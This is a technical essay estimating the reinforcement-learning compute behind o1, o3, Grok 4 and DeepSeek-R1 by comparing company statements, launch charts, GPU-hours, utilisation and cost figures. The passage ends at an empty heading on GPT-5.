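Suppose that o1's final run took 1 unit and its experiments took 4, for a total of 5. If "ten times" covers the whole effort, o3 took 50 units, and the growth in the final run depends on how OpenAI divided them:

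- with 10 units for experiments and 40 for the final run, the final run grew 40-fold;
- with the same division as for o1, 40 units for experiments and 10 for the final run, it grew tenfold;
- with 45 units for experiments and 5 for the final run, it grew only fivefold.

The first case is plausible if OpenAI had learned from o1 what worked and could put most of its compute into one large run. The third is plausible if tool use and images required a lot of new experimentation.

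The chart makes the broad count less likely. Each point pairs a score with an amount of compute, and the natural amount to plot is what OpenAI had used on that version of the model so far. Any experiments before the first o1 point would be subject to the same limit of a thousandth as pretraining. The presenter's wording is looser, since the compute a company puts in "to produce" a model could easily include failed runs. The presenter may have been describing the chart or quoting an internal total.

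### Two models called o3

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the one it previewed in December 2024. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, reports that OpenAI confirmed this and listed several differences. The preview worked only with text, while the released model also accepts images. OpenAI included 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but did not train the released model directly on it. OpenAI also fine-tuned the released model for chat and other products, and offered less test-time compute with it.

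The o3 preview scored 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at its low compute setting and 88 per cent at its high one, while the released o3 scored 41 per cent at low reasoning effort and 53 per cent at medium. The settings differ, so the gap does not measure a loss of ability. The launch presenters said OpenAI had optimised the new version for cost and practical use, which lowered its scores on some benchmarks.

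The tenfold figure dates from o3's April launch and presumably describes the model released then. OpenAI's December statements credited o3's gains to more RL but gave no number. The released o3 may have continued the preview's training run or come from a new one, so the figure should not be assumed to apply to the preview. Anyone calculating a monthly growth rate from o1 to o3 also has to choose which o3's date to use.

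OpenAI also does not say which version of o1 it used in the training comparison, though this uncertainty is smaller. In the system card, it notes that its comparison scores for o1 come from the latest version of the model and may differ slightly from those at launch.

### How far the wording can go

The most the evidence supports is that OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used more than ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and that it almost certainly meant RL compute. The statement is on record. We have to infer that it meant RL compute, but the inference is well supported because it fits the chart, the heading over the written sentence and the reply in the launch video.

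In one essay, Epoch AI writes that OpenAI was "almost certainly" referring to RL compute and that the axis "likely" shows it, but later writes that "we know" o3 is a tenfold scale-up. Ord writes without hedging that o3 used about ten times as much RL training as o1, which is reasonable shorthand once the reader has seen the argument. Other versions of the claim add details that OpenAI did not disclose.

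| Wording | Where it goes too far |
|---|---|
| o3 took ten times as much compute to train as o1 | Readers will take this to mean total training compute, which probably grew much less |
| OpenAI increased training compute tenfold over "previous models" (McKay) | OpenAI's spoken comparison was with o1 alone |
| OpenAI confirmed that RL compute grew tenfold | OpenAI attached the number to "training compute" and mentioned RL in the surrounding remarks |
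| o3's RL took ten times as many FLOP | OpenAI gave no unit |
| o3 practised on ten times as many problems | Longer rollouts or a larger base model could account for much of the increase |
| o3 is better than o1 because it had ten times the compute | OpenAI also credited better RL algorithms, and it trained o3 to use tools |

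## Testing xAI's claim that RL compute approached pretraining compute

When xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, it compared the model's RL compute with its pretraining compute, whereas OpenAI compared one model's RL compute with another's. xAI's claim is bolder but easier to check, because outsiders can estimate pretraining compute from the size of the cluster and the time available.

### The chart and the statements around it

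The opening slide of the launch video is a bar chart of training compute for successive Grok models, with each bar divided into pretraining and RL. In Grok 4's bar, the two parts are about the same size. The pretraining part is also level with Grok 3's, which suggests that xAI either ran RL on the model it had pretrained for Grok 3 or pretrained a new one with as much compute.

The bars aren't labeled in FLOP, GPU-hours or dollars, and the presenters didn't give a unit. According to the machine transcript of the video in Metacast's *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), nobody says in the remarks about the slide that the two kinds of compute were equal. The claim therefore rests on the drawing and the written phrase "at pretraining scale". xAI says in its announcement that it used Colossus, its 200,000-GPU cluster, to run RL at that scale, which could mean as many chips, GPU-hours or FLOP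 as pretraining.

A second chart in the announcement plots accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts) against compute, again with no units on the compute axis. In the video, a presenter says the model started with single-digit accuracy and eventually solved a quarter of the problems without tools. Like the o1 panels, the chart shows accuracy rising with training but not how much compute the training used.

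xAI's written and spoken claims use several different baselines. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, identifies the speakers.

| Source | Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, in writing | RL "at pretraining scale" | Pretraining, presumably Grok 4's own |
| xAI, in writing | "over an order of magnitude more compute" | Whatever "had been used previously" |
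| xAI, in writing | Compute efficiency of training up 6 times | Not stated |
| Elon Musk | 100 times more training | Grok 2 |
| Jimmy Ba, xAI co-founder | Ten times more RL compute | Any other model |

### Which claims can be true together

Let Grok 2's training compute be 1 unit. Musk said that training grew by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4, so Grok 3 would have 10 units and Grok 4 100. But if xAI drew the bars to scale, Grok 4 has 10 units of pretraining and 10 of RL, or 20 in total. To reach 100, it would need 90 units of RL, nine times its pretraining.

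Tony Wu, an xAI researcher, qualified Musk's remark almost immediately. According to Metacast's transcript, he said there are "two types of training compute", and that pretraining grew between Grok 2 and Grok 3 while the extra compute for Grok 4 went into reasoning and RL. On this account, Musk's figure of 100 multiplies a tenfold rise in pretraining compute by a tenfold rise in RL compute. If Grok 2's pretraining is 1 unit and Grok 3's reasoning version also used 1 unit of RL, the total compute for the three generations was 1, 11 and 20 units.

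The chart would be consistent with Musk's figure if its axis were logarithmic. If the axis started at 1 unit and the pretraining segment reached 10, an RL segment of the same height stacked on top would end at 100, representing 90 units of RL compute. However, as shown below, the hardware is not consistent with that much RL.

The written tenfold claim has at least two readings. The Information, a technology news site, takes it to mean ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. This fits the chart, where RL rises from 1 unit to 10. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes it to mean ten times all the processing used to train the previous version. That would put Grok 4 at about 110 units, 100 of them RL, which contradicts the chart.

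Ba's claim is compatible with The Information's reading if no rival had used more RL compute than Grok 3. However, xAI couldn't check this, because its rivals don't publish how much they use. In the transcript, Ba also presents the claim as a question rather than a result. He asks what would happen if xAI put all 200,000 GPUs into RL, with ten times more compute than any other model, and then calls this the story of Grok 4.

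Measuring the bars would add little evidence. On a proportional chart, Grok 2's bar should be a tenth as tall as Grok 3's, and Grok 3's RL compute should be drawn a tenth as tall as Grok 4's. A designer who had only the round multipliers from the presentation would draw the same proportions, so a perfect match would not show that xAI had plotted measured compute.

### What Dan Roberts's slide showed in May 2025

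Analysts sometimes compare the Grok 4 chart with a similar-looking slide that OpenAI's Dan Roberts showed at Sequoia Capital's event two months earlier, in which RL compute grows until it exceeds pretraining compute. But Roberts's slide was mostly a projection of future growth.

In the transcript by Roger's Note, this schematic drawing showed two existing models, o1 with some RL compute and o3 with perhaps a little more. The speaker placed a model with a large amount of RL compute "at some point in the future" and one completely dominated by RL later than that, qualifying both with "perhaps".

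In the talk, Roberts showed the o1 chart and the plot of GPT-4's loss. Both relate performance to compute, but neither shows how a model's compute was divided between pretraining and RL. He said that OpenAI's communications staff had blacked out the slide on the company's plan, and he described the plan as scaling up compute.

Roberts said the idea that RL would dominate was contrarian, and contrasted it with an old slide by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that showed pretraining as a cake and RL as the cherry on top. He said he might keep the cake the same size and crush it with a giant cherry. Patel and AJ reproduced Roberts's slide in June 2025 under the caption "Where the labs want to go", which describes it fairly. It is a misreading to cite the slide as evidence that RL took up most of the compute for o3 or any other 2025 model.

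xAI's chart is about a finished model, and xAI did not call it schematic. It is therefore the stronger claim of the two, though it has no better scale.

### Why equal GPU-hours are not equal FLOP

If "pretraining scale" refers to GPU-hours, Grok 4's RL stage probably performed far fewer operations than its pretraining, because memory bandwidth limits how fast GPUs generate rollouts. Researchers who build RL software have measured the share of training time spent on rollouts, which allows a rough estimate of utilisation.

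Suppose that the same chips generate the rollouts and update the weights, that updates run at 30 per cent utilisation, and that rollouts take a share r of the time. The updates then fill the remaining 1 − r and account for 6 of every 8 FLOP (generation takes the other 2), so

average utilisation = 30% × (1 − r) × 8/6

*History Rhymes* (2025), which presents a system for faster RL, reports that rollouts took 84 per cent of training time for a model trained on code and 91 per cent for one trained on mathematics, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens or more, the share was over 95 per cent. *ROSE* (2026) reports over 70 per cent for agentic RL, in which the model acts in a software environment over many steps. The last column assumes that pretraining also runs at 30 per cent.

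| Setting | Rollouts' share of time | Average utilisation in RL | RL FLOP per pretraining FLOP, at equal GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE, agentic tasks | over 70% | under 12% | under 0.40 |
| History Rhymes, code, 16,000 tokens | 84% | 6% | 0.21 |
| History Rhymes, mathematics, 16,000 tokens | 91% | 4% | 0.12 |
| History Rhymes, 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | under 2% | under 0.07 |

These rows come from academic-style test systems, and xAI had a strong incentive to do better on a run of this size. Still, the figures are in roughly the same range as the 5 to 20 per cent that Epoch AI assumes for RL, though Epoch AI uses 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix to the same analysis.

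Part of the loss comes from waiting, because a few rollouts run much longer than the rest and the update can't start until they finish. *ROSE* found that three quarters of rollouts finished within 30 per cent of the rollout time, and *History Rhymes* recorded a GPU idle for about 76 per cent of the rollout phase in one training step. A setup on Nvidia's H200 chips measured in *TIDE* (2026) lost less, with uneven rollouts wasting only 12.6 per cent of the GPU-hours spent on generation, or 8.4 per cent of the whole run's GPU-hours. But *TIDE* compares its setup with the fastest generation the hardware can manage, which is also limited by memory, so eliminating the waiting would not make generation use the chip's arithmetic as fully as pretraining does.

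Grok 4's prices are a cruder check. xAI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Reading input is similar to pretraining because the chip can process many tokens at once, and writing output is the same kind of work as a rollout. If prices are proportional to GPU time, generating a token takes five times as much GPU time as reading one, so generation runs at a fifth of the utilisation.

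If xAI trained on all its rollouts, Grok 4's RL took about half as many FLOP as its pretraining at equal GPU-hours, rather than a fifth, because only generation runs at a fifth of pretraining's speed. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. At the lower speed, the first 2 take as long as 10 would at full speed, so the 8 FLOP take 16 units of time and average utilisation is half that of pretraining. The prices also include a profit margin of unknown size, so we can't tell from them whether the ratio was a half, a fifth or something lower.

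### Estimates of Grok 4's total training compute

Any estimate of the total has to start from Grok 3, which xAI apparently pretrained on 100,000 H100s. If the run lasted three months at 40 per cent utilisation,

100,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 1e15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1e26 FLOP

If xAI used 8-bit numbers, the chips' peak speed would double and the same run would come to about 6.2e26 FLOP. Outsiders reading the chart have wavered between these two figures, roughly 3e26 and 6e26. The tenfold increase over Grok 2 that Musk described supports the lower one, because Epoch AI estimates Grok 2's training compute at 3.0e25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6e26, between the two.

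The 40 per cent utilisation figure is also a guess. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 per cent for steady pretraining on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18 per cent once the slow periods after restarts are included. At 20 per cent, Grok 3's three months would come to only 1.6e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5e26 FLOP and calls the run the largest known. In a separate analysis, it estimates that the model took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3's training and an assumption about how far xAI scaled it up. Epoch AI then multiplies those hours by a rental price of about $2 per hour to get a cost of $490 million, and by the chips' power draw to get 310 GWh of electricity. Both results depend on the estimated hours, so neither can confirm that estimate.

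The two estimates are hard to reconcile. At a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second per chip, 246 million chip-hours would yield 8.9e26 FLOP at full utilisation, so 5e26 requires an average utilisation of 56 per cent. That is well above what Epoch AI assumes elsewhere for either stage. With 8-bit arithmetic, the required utilisation would be 28 per cent, which is believable for pretraining but high for a run with a large RL stage. The estimates may assume different number formats.

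There's a similar tension with Grok 3. If xAI reused Grok 3's pretraining for Grok 4, and that pretraining makes up most of Epoch AI's 4.6e26 FLOP estimate for Grok 3, a Grok 4 total of 5e26 leaves only about 4e25 for RL, or 9 per cent of pretraining. Both estimates are too uncertain for their difference to serve as an estimate of RL compute. Still, an analyst can't cite them as support for RL compute equal to pretraining compute, which would put Grok 4's total at around 9e26.

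| Assumption | Pretraining | RL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal GPU-hours, with RL at 10% utilisation | 3.1e26 | 0.8e26 | 3.9e26 |
| Epoch AI's total, split equally | 2.5e26 | 2.5e26 | 5.0e26 |
| Equal FLOP, from three months at 40% | 3.1e26 | 3.1e26 | 6.2e26 |
| Equal FLOP, from Epoch AI's Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 4.6e26 | 9.2e26 |

The totals differ by a factor of 2.4, but the RL figures differ by a factor of nearly six, so Grok 4's RL compute is much less certain than its total compute.

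Epoch AI warns that its figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as "often vague". The figures therefore can't be used to verify those statements. Others have suggested a total of 1e27, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calls that dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 1e26.

### Whether the cluster could have done the work

A check that doesn't depend on Epoch AI's method is to ask how long the RL would have taken. At 30 per cent utilisation, Colossus could perform

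200,000 × 1e15 × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2e24 FLOP a day

Half of Epoch AI's total, or 2.5e26 FLOP, would take about 48 days at this rate and about 145 days at 10 per cent utilisation. xAI presented Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July, 142 days later.

| RL compute | Days at 30% utilisation | Days at 10% utilisation | Lowest utilisation that fits into 142 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5e26 | 48 | 145 | 10% |
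| 3.1e26 | 60 | 179 | 13% |
| 4.6e26 | 89 | 266 | 19% |

Matching pretraining in FLOP was possible, but it would have been difficult at the utilisation the rollout measurements suggest. Even the smallest of the three figures requires the whole cluster for the whole period at 10 per cent utilisation. Matching it in GPU-hours would have been easy, because three months on 100,000 chips is 216 million GPU-hours, which 200,000 chips can supply in 45 days at any utilisation. The chart therefore more plausibly shows GPU-hours, although the arithmetic doesn't rule out FLOP.

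The 142 days are only a rough limit. xAI could have begun the RL for Grok 4 before 17 February, since it must have finished pretraining Grok 3 before presenting it. But it had to stop in time to test Grok 4, and Colossus may not have had all 200,000 GPUs in February. xAI was also using the chips for other work. Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 used version six of the company's foundation model, and that version seven was in training and due to finish within weeks. If RL used only half the cluster on average, reaching 2.5e26 FLOP would have required a utilisation of about 20 per cent.

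His remark also leaves open whether version six was Grok 3's pretrained model. If xAI pretrained a new model between February and July, a 2.5e26 FLOP run at 30 per cent utilisation would have occupied the full cluster for 48 days. That would have left 94 days for RL, which would have needed 15 per cent utilisation to match the pretraining compute.

Passing this test means that xAI had enough hardware, but it isn't evidence that xAI used the hardware this way, since an RL stage a tenth as large would pass more easily. The test is more useful for ruling claims out. A hundred times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2 is 3e27 FLOP. Subtracting 3e26 for pretraining leaves 2.7e27, which would have kept all of Colossus busy for 521 days at 30 per cent utilisation, or about 260 with 8-bit arithmetic. Musk's "100 times" therefore can't describe physical operations. The test also rules out DeepLearning.AI's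 reading that Grok 4 took ten times as much processing as all of Grok 3's training.

### Whether the sixfold efficiency gain is part of the claimed compute

xAI says that new infrastructure and algorithmic work raised the compute efficiency of its training by a factor of six. Better infrastructure can keep the chips busier, so that each GPU-hour yields more FLOP. A better algorithm can reach the same accuracy with fewer FLOP. Developers sometimes combine such a gain with the physical amount and speak of "effective compute", meaning the compute that the old method would have needed for the same result.

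Suppose Grok 3's RL used 1 unit of compute. If xAI's tenfold increase was in physical compute and the whole sixfold efficiency gain was algorithmic, Grok 4's RL used 10 units, equivalent to 60 at Grok 3's efficiency. If the increase was in effective compute, which already includes the efficiency gain, Grok 4's RL used only about 1.7 physical units. The first reading fits xAI's wording better. xAI lists the efficiency gain among the things that made the run possible, then says in a separate sentence that it trained on "over an order of magnitude more compute", which more naturally means physical compute.

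The chart is harder to interpret. If its RL bars showed effective compute and its pretraining bars showed physical compute, equal areas would mean that RL used a sixth as many operations as pretraining, or about 5e25 FLOP given 3.1e26 FLOP for pretraining. But xAI did not indicate that it mixed units this way.

A gain in utilisation would have the opposite effect on the estimates. Going from 2 to 12 per cent, the bottom and top of the range in the rollout table, is also a sixfold improvement, but the GPUs would actually perform the extra operations. xAI could then have performed ten times the FLOP with 1.7 times the GPU-hours. A utilisation of 12 per cent would also have allowed 2.5e26 FLOP of RL in about 120 days on the full cluster. Since xAI credits both kinds of work and doesn't say how much each contributed, the gain may have made equal FLOP achievable or made the claimed compute look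 larger than it was.

Musk's figure could be roughly right if it refers to effective compute. Multiplying Grok 4's 20 units by six to account for efficiency gives the equivalent of 120 of Grok 2's, close to the hundredfold increase he announced. The match is probably a coincidence, because he simply described two tenfold steps and did not mention efficiency.

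## Putting an absolute number on o1 and o3

To turn OpenAI's ratios into FLOP, an analyst has to assume that o1's RL compute was similar to some reference point, then multiply by ten for o3. In May 2025 Epoch AI collected four possible reference points: the models DeepSeek-R1, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning, and Amodei's remark about spending on RL.

Using several weak anchors is safer than relying on the best one, provided that their faults differ. The R1 figure depends on a guess about how many rollouts DeepSeek generated, the Nvidia figure depends on a guess about utilisation, and Amodei may have been using round numbers. These errors have no common cause, so agreement between the anchors would probably not be a coincidence. But two sources that repeat the same number count as one, and averaging cannot remove the fault these anchors share, which is that none of them comes from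 OpenAI. If OpenAI needed far more RL compute to pioneer reasoning models than other developers needed to follow, every anchor is too low.

### Three models with published training details

Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was about 6e23 FLOP, at a cost of about $1 million. This was 20 per cent of what DeepSeek had spent on pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3. Ege Erdil derived it in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, soon after the model's release:

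8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 rollouts × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1e12 tokens

2.1e12 × 37e9 active parameters × 8 ≈ 6e23 FLOP

The 8 matches the usual count for RL, but Erdil reached it differently. He allowed 4 FLOP per parameter for generating a token, because V3's attention mechanism makes long answers unusually compute-intensive, and 4 for computing the weight changes. He took the number of steps and the average answer length from DeepSeek's graphs. The 1,024 and the 64 came from an earlier DeepSeek project. He called them the biggest source of uncertainty and said the real number of questions might well be half as large.

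R1's training method is a better reason than its scores to use it as a stand-in for o1. DeepSeek first trained a precursor, R1-Zero, by running RL directly on the pretrained V3 without showing it any worked examples. DeepSeek's researchers also say that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek therefore had to use its own compute to get the model to discover long reasoning, as OpenAI presumably did. The two models also score alike. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 71.5 per cent for R1 and 75.7 for o1 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 65.9 against 63.4 on a programming benchmark. But similar scores are poor evidence of similar compute, as the tiny RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning shows.

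The main reason for doubt is model size. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the figure for o1. Epoch AI thinks o1 is probably larger because it costs much more to run, but the visible evidence for that running cost is o1's price. Erdil attributes most of the gap between o1's price of $60 per million output tokens and R1's $2.20 to OpenAI's profit margin. Either company could have trained more efficiently. DeepSeek had fewer chips and so more reason to save compute, while OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

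Nvidia disclosed the GPU time for Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL training, so estimating the compute doesn't require guessing the number of rollouts. The training took 140,000 H100-hours, or about 1e23 FLOP, which is less than 1 per cent of the 4e25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the model Nvidia started from. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports that RL raised the 253-billion-parameter model's GPQA Diamond score from 66.4 to 76.0 per cent, above R1's score.

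But the score of 66.4 came largely from imitation, since Nvidia had first trained the model on reasoning chains written by R1. OpenAI had no such model to imitate when it built o1, so RL presumably had to produce more of o1's reasoning ability. If so, 140,000 GPU-hours is more likely to be too low for o1 than too high.

Microsoft's figure of under 1e20 FLOP applies only to a variant called Phi-4-reasoning-plus. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Phi-4-reasoning itself had only supervised fine-tuning, and Microsoft then added what it calls "a bit of RL". That RL used about 6,400 problems, all in mathematics, and improved accuracy significantly. The result might apply to the leftmost points on the o3 launch chart, since it shows that the first gains from RL can take little compute. But we can't use it to estimate the compute behind the finished o1, because Microsoft's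 model has only 14 billion parameters and had already learned from the answers of OpenAI's o3-mini. Microsoft could keep its own RL short because OpenAI had already done the long RL that produced those answers.

Epoch AI did not turn these anchors into a figure for o1. It concluded that o1 and probably o3 were below the largest training runs, which exceeded 1e26 FLOP, but not by many orders of magnitude, because R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had both passed 1e23. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* drops these hedges and states that reasoning training "typically" takes between 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP. That range is based on two models and omits Microsoft's, which the same article describes a few paragraphs earlier.

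### What Amodei's dollar figures can support

In January 2025 Amodei wrote that "spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". At $2 per GPU-hour, $1M buys 500,000 GPU-hours and $0.1M buys 50,000.

He may have been estimating what companies had spent. In the sentence before the dollar figures, he says that RL spending was small "for all players", so readers would naturally take the figures as examples of "small". If he meant them that way, o1's RL cost something like $1 million or less.

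He may also have been illustrating how scaling works. The two amounts are round, exactly a factor of ten apart and not tied to any model, which is how people in the field usually talk about a step in compute. If so, the remark does not rule out $3 million for o1, or even $10 million.

A third possibility is that the figures describe Anthropic's own experiments, the only ones whose costs he would have seen. They would then show how little a well-equipped lab could spend to get large gains in late 2024, but not how much OpenAI spent.

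The most natural reading seems to be that the dollar figures are illustrative, but the text does not confirm this. Low current spending also suited his argument, which was that DeepSeek could match much richer companies for the moment, at what he called a "crossover point", but that chips would matter more once spending rose. The general claim that spending was small is therefore more useful than the dollar figures, because it could still be true even if he were wrong about OpenAI by a factor of several.

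He went on to say that companies were working to scale RL up to "hundreds of millions and billions" of dollars, which implies that none had got there yet. Epoch AI converted this into a ceiling by using DeepSeek-V3 as an exchange rate. V3's pretraining took 3e24 FLOP and cost about $6 million, so $200 million would buy

3e24 × 200/6 = 1e26 FLOP

By this reasoning, o1's RL used well under 1e26 FLOP. The upper bound is less certain for o3, which OpenAI released three months after the essay. The dollar-to-FLOP conversion rate is also one for pretraining, and DeepSeek's later figures show that a dollar spent on RL bought far fewer operations than a dollar spent on pretraining.

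### Checking the R1 estimate against DeepSeek's figures

The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the batch size and cost of the RL, which the original omitted. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. It used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create data for supervised fine-tuning and 41,000 to train R1, for a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version in Nature, gives the same batch size and number of steps. These are the company's own numbers, and peer review is not an audit of its hardware, but they are detailed enough for an outsider to check each term in Erdil's estimate.

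Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts, and there were 10,400 steps. That makes 5.3 million rollouts, where Erdil's guess implied 524 million. The average length is less certain. He read it as 4,000 tokens, but after step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum to 65,536 tokens and the answers became much longer. If they averaged about 13,000 tokens from then on, the overall average was about 6,000, and with Erdil's own multiplier

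5.3e6 × 6,000 × 37e9 × 8 ≈ 9.5e21 FLOP

An average of 4,000 tokens would give 6e21, and 10,000 would give 1.6e22. Adding the passes that Erdil left out, for the frozen reference model and processing each rollout again during the update, raises the multiplier to about 12 and the middle figure to 1.4e22. So 1e22 is a fair round number.

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate | From DeepSeek's figures | Overestimated by |
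|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 524 million | 5.3 million | 98 times |
| Tokens generated | 2.1 trillion | 32 billion | 66 times |
| FLOP | 6.1e23 | 9.5e21 | 64 times |
| FLOP per second per chip | 3.4e14 | 2.6e13 | 13 times |
| H800-hours | 490,000 | 101,000 | 4.9 times |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $1 million | $202,000 | 5 times |

Erdil's estimate was thus about 64 times too high in FLOP but only about five times too high in GPU-hours. He also overestimated the chips' speed by a factor of about 13, because he assumed that RL ran as efficiently as V3's pretraining, and this second error cancelled much of the first. His $1 million estimate for the cost of everything after pretraining was 3.4 times DeepSeek's total of $294,000.

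Nearly all of the error in the FLOP estimate comes from the batch size. DeepSeek's batch size of 512 is the number of rollouts, not questions. If the 1,024 in its earlier project was also a number of rollouts, Erdil's calculation includes an extra factor of 64. Without that factor, his formula gives 9.7e21 FLOP, which almost exactly matches the recount.

The conclusion depends heavily on the batch size, which should be taken as 512 outputs per step. DeepSeek also writes that each rollout phase generated 8,192 outputs, but it split these into 16 batches of 512, one for each step, so the 10,400 steps took only 650 phases. Multiplying 10,400 by 8,192 would therefore be a mistake. If there had been 10,400 phases, each would have lasted 69 seconds, far too short to write an answer of 32,768 tokens.

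The 650 phases also explain why the chips did so little arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* says the H800 has the same computing power as the H100, so 2.6e13 FLOP per second is a utilisation of about 2.6 per cent. With thousands of rollouts in each phase, a few probably reached the maximum length and kept the rest waiting. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Erdil gives for DeepSeek's public service, waiting for those longest answers would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours. Erdil predicted the length of the run well, estimating seven to eight days when it took eight and a quarter, but he assumed 2,048 chips and DeepSeek used 512.

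The GPU-hours alone rule out the original figure, at least in 16-bit arithmetic, because 101,000 GPU-hours at full utilisation could yield no more than 3.6e23 FLOP.

Two later papers compare DeepSeek's RL with its pretraining in GPU-hours but call the result a percentage of compute. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 H800-hours, "3.75% of its pre-training compute". *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) had already said this in nearly the same words and with the same citation, so the 2026 paper is not independent confirmation. The percentage is 100,000 divided by the 2.66 million GPU-hours of V3's pretraining. In FLOP, R1-Zero's RL was about 0.3 per cent of pretraining, which is the figure to compare with Epoch AI's 20 per cent.

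*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives about 5 per cent because it counts all 147,000 hours. In the strict sense of RL compute, R1's RL took at most 41,000 hours. R1-Zero was a separate model whose outputs helped to train R1. R1-Zero is the better basis for estimating o1, because it had to learn to reason at length without worked examples.

The correction also weakens Epoch AI's conclusion about o1 and o3. R1 no longer counts as an example above 1e23 FLOP, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra reaches that level only if Nvidia achieved at least 20 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI had expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs by 2026 if the frontier was near R1 and grew tenfold every three to five months. Starting 64 times lower would delay that by five to nine months. The ceiling is also lower, because R1-Zero's RL yielded about a tenth as many FLOP per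 dollar as V3's pretraining. At that rate, $200 million would buy about 1e25 FLOP rather than 1e26.

### A combined range

Phi-4-reasoning drops out, for the reasons given above. The other anchors supply a low, a middle and a high case for o1:

- R1-Zero, as recounted, for the low case;
- Llama-Nemotron Ultra at 10 per cent utilisation for the middle;
- Amodei's $1 million at 20 per cent utilisation for the high case.

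The size factor accounts for the possibility that o1 was larger than the anchor's model but generated the same number of tokens. It is 1 in the low case, which assumes that o1 used no more parameters per token than R1. It is also 1 in the middle case, because o1 could be larger or smaller than Nvidia's 253-billion-parameter model. It is 3 in the high case. The last column multiplies the o1 estimate by ten to give an estimate for o3, assuming that OpenAI's statement refers to RL compute.

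| Case | GPU-hours | Utilisation | FLOP of anchor | Size factor | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 101,000 | 2.6% | 1e22 | 1 | 1e22 | 1e23 |
| Middle | 140,000 | 10% | 5e22 | 1 | 5e22 | 5e23 |
| High | 500,000 | 20% | 3.6e23 | 3 | 1e24 | 1e25 |

This puts o1's RL compute between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP and o3's between 1e23 and 1e25 FLOP, with the most likely values nearer the lower end of each range. The limits are judgements and have no statistical confidence level.

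The middle value has some independent support. If a model with 185 billion active parameters, five times as many as R1, generated R1-Zero's 32 billion tokens, its RL would also take about 5e22 FLOP. The agreement is partly luck, since assuming a different utilisation for Nvidia's run would change the figure by a factor of two or more.

Utilisation contributes most to the width of the range. It differs by a factor of nearly eight between the low and high cases, compared with five for GPU-hours and three for size. The tenfold step to o3 adds little by comparison. Analysts should work in GPU-hours where they can, because they then don't need to estimate utilisation and the range shrinks from a factor of about 100 to one of 15. In those units, o1's RL took between 100,000 and 1.5 million GPU-hours, or $200,000 to $3 million at $2 an hour. The figures for o3 are ten times higher if OpenAI's ratio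 holds in GPU-hours.

The open runs used surprisingly similar numbers of GPU-hours. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B took 200 GPUs for four weeks, or about 134,000 GPU-hours. The largest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* took 100,000. This similarity doesn't establish how much compute a reasoning model needs, because the models differ greatly in size and the chips in speed, and the total may reflect what developers of this kind are willing to spend on one run.

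OpenAI's budget does not rule out an amount well above the range. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including $480 million (9.6 per cent) on final training runs. The high case for o1 would be less than 1 per cent of that.

The o3 launch chart casts doubt on the bottom of the range. If o1's RL training took 1e22 FLOP in total, the first plotted point took a thousandth of that, or 1e19. For a model with R1's number of active parameters, this is about 34 million tokens, or 3,400 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, which is about seven steps of R1-Zero's training. Yet the model already scores about 26 per cent on AIME at that point. The low case remains possible, because shorter early rollouts would allow more attempts with the same compute, and supervised fine-tuning before the first point could explain the score without much RL.

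At the top of the range, 1e25 FLOP, o3's RL compute would equal Ord's figure for its pretraining compute. This is hard to reconcile with Roberts's slide or with Patel and AJ's account, both of which put RL well below pretraining in mid-2025. In the middle case, o3's RL compute would be about 5 per cent of its pretraining compute, which fits both sources.

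## Extending the estimates to GPT-5 and the models of 2026

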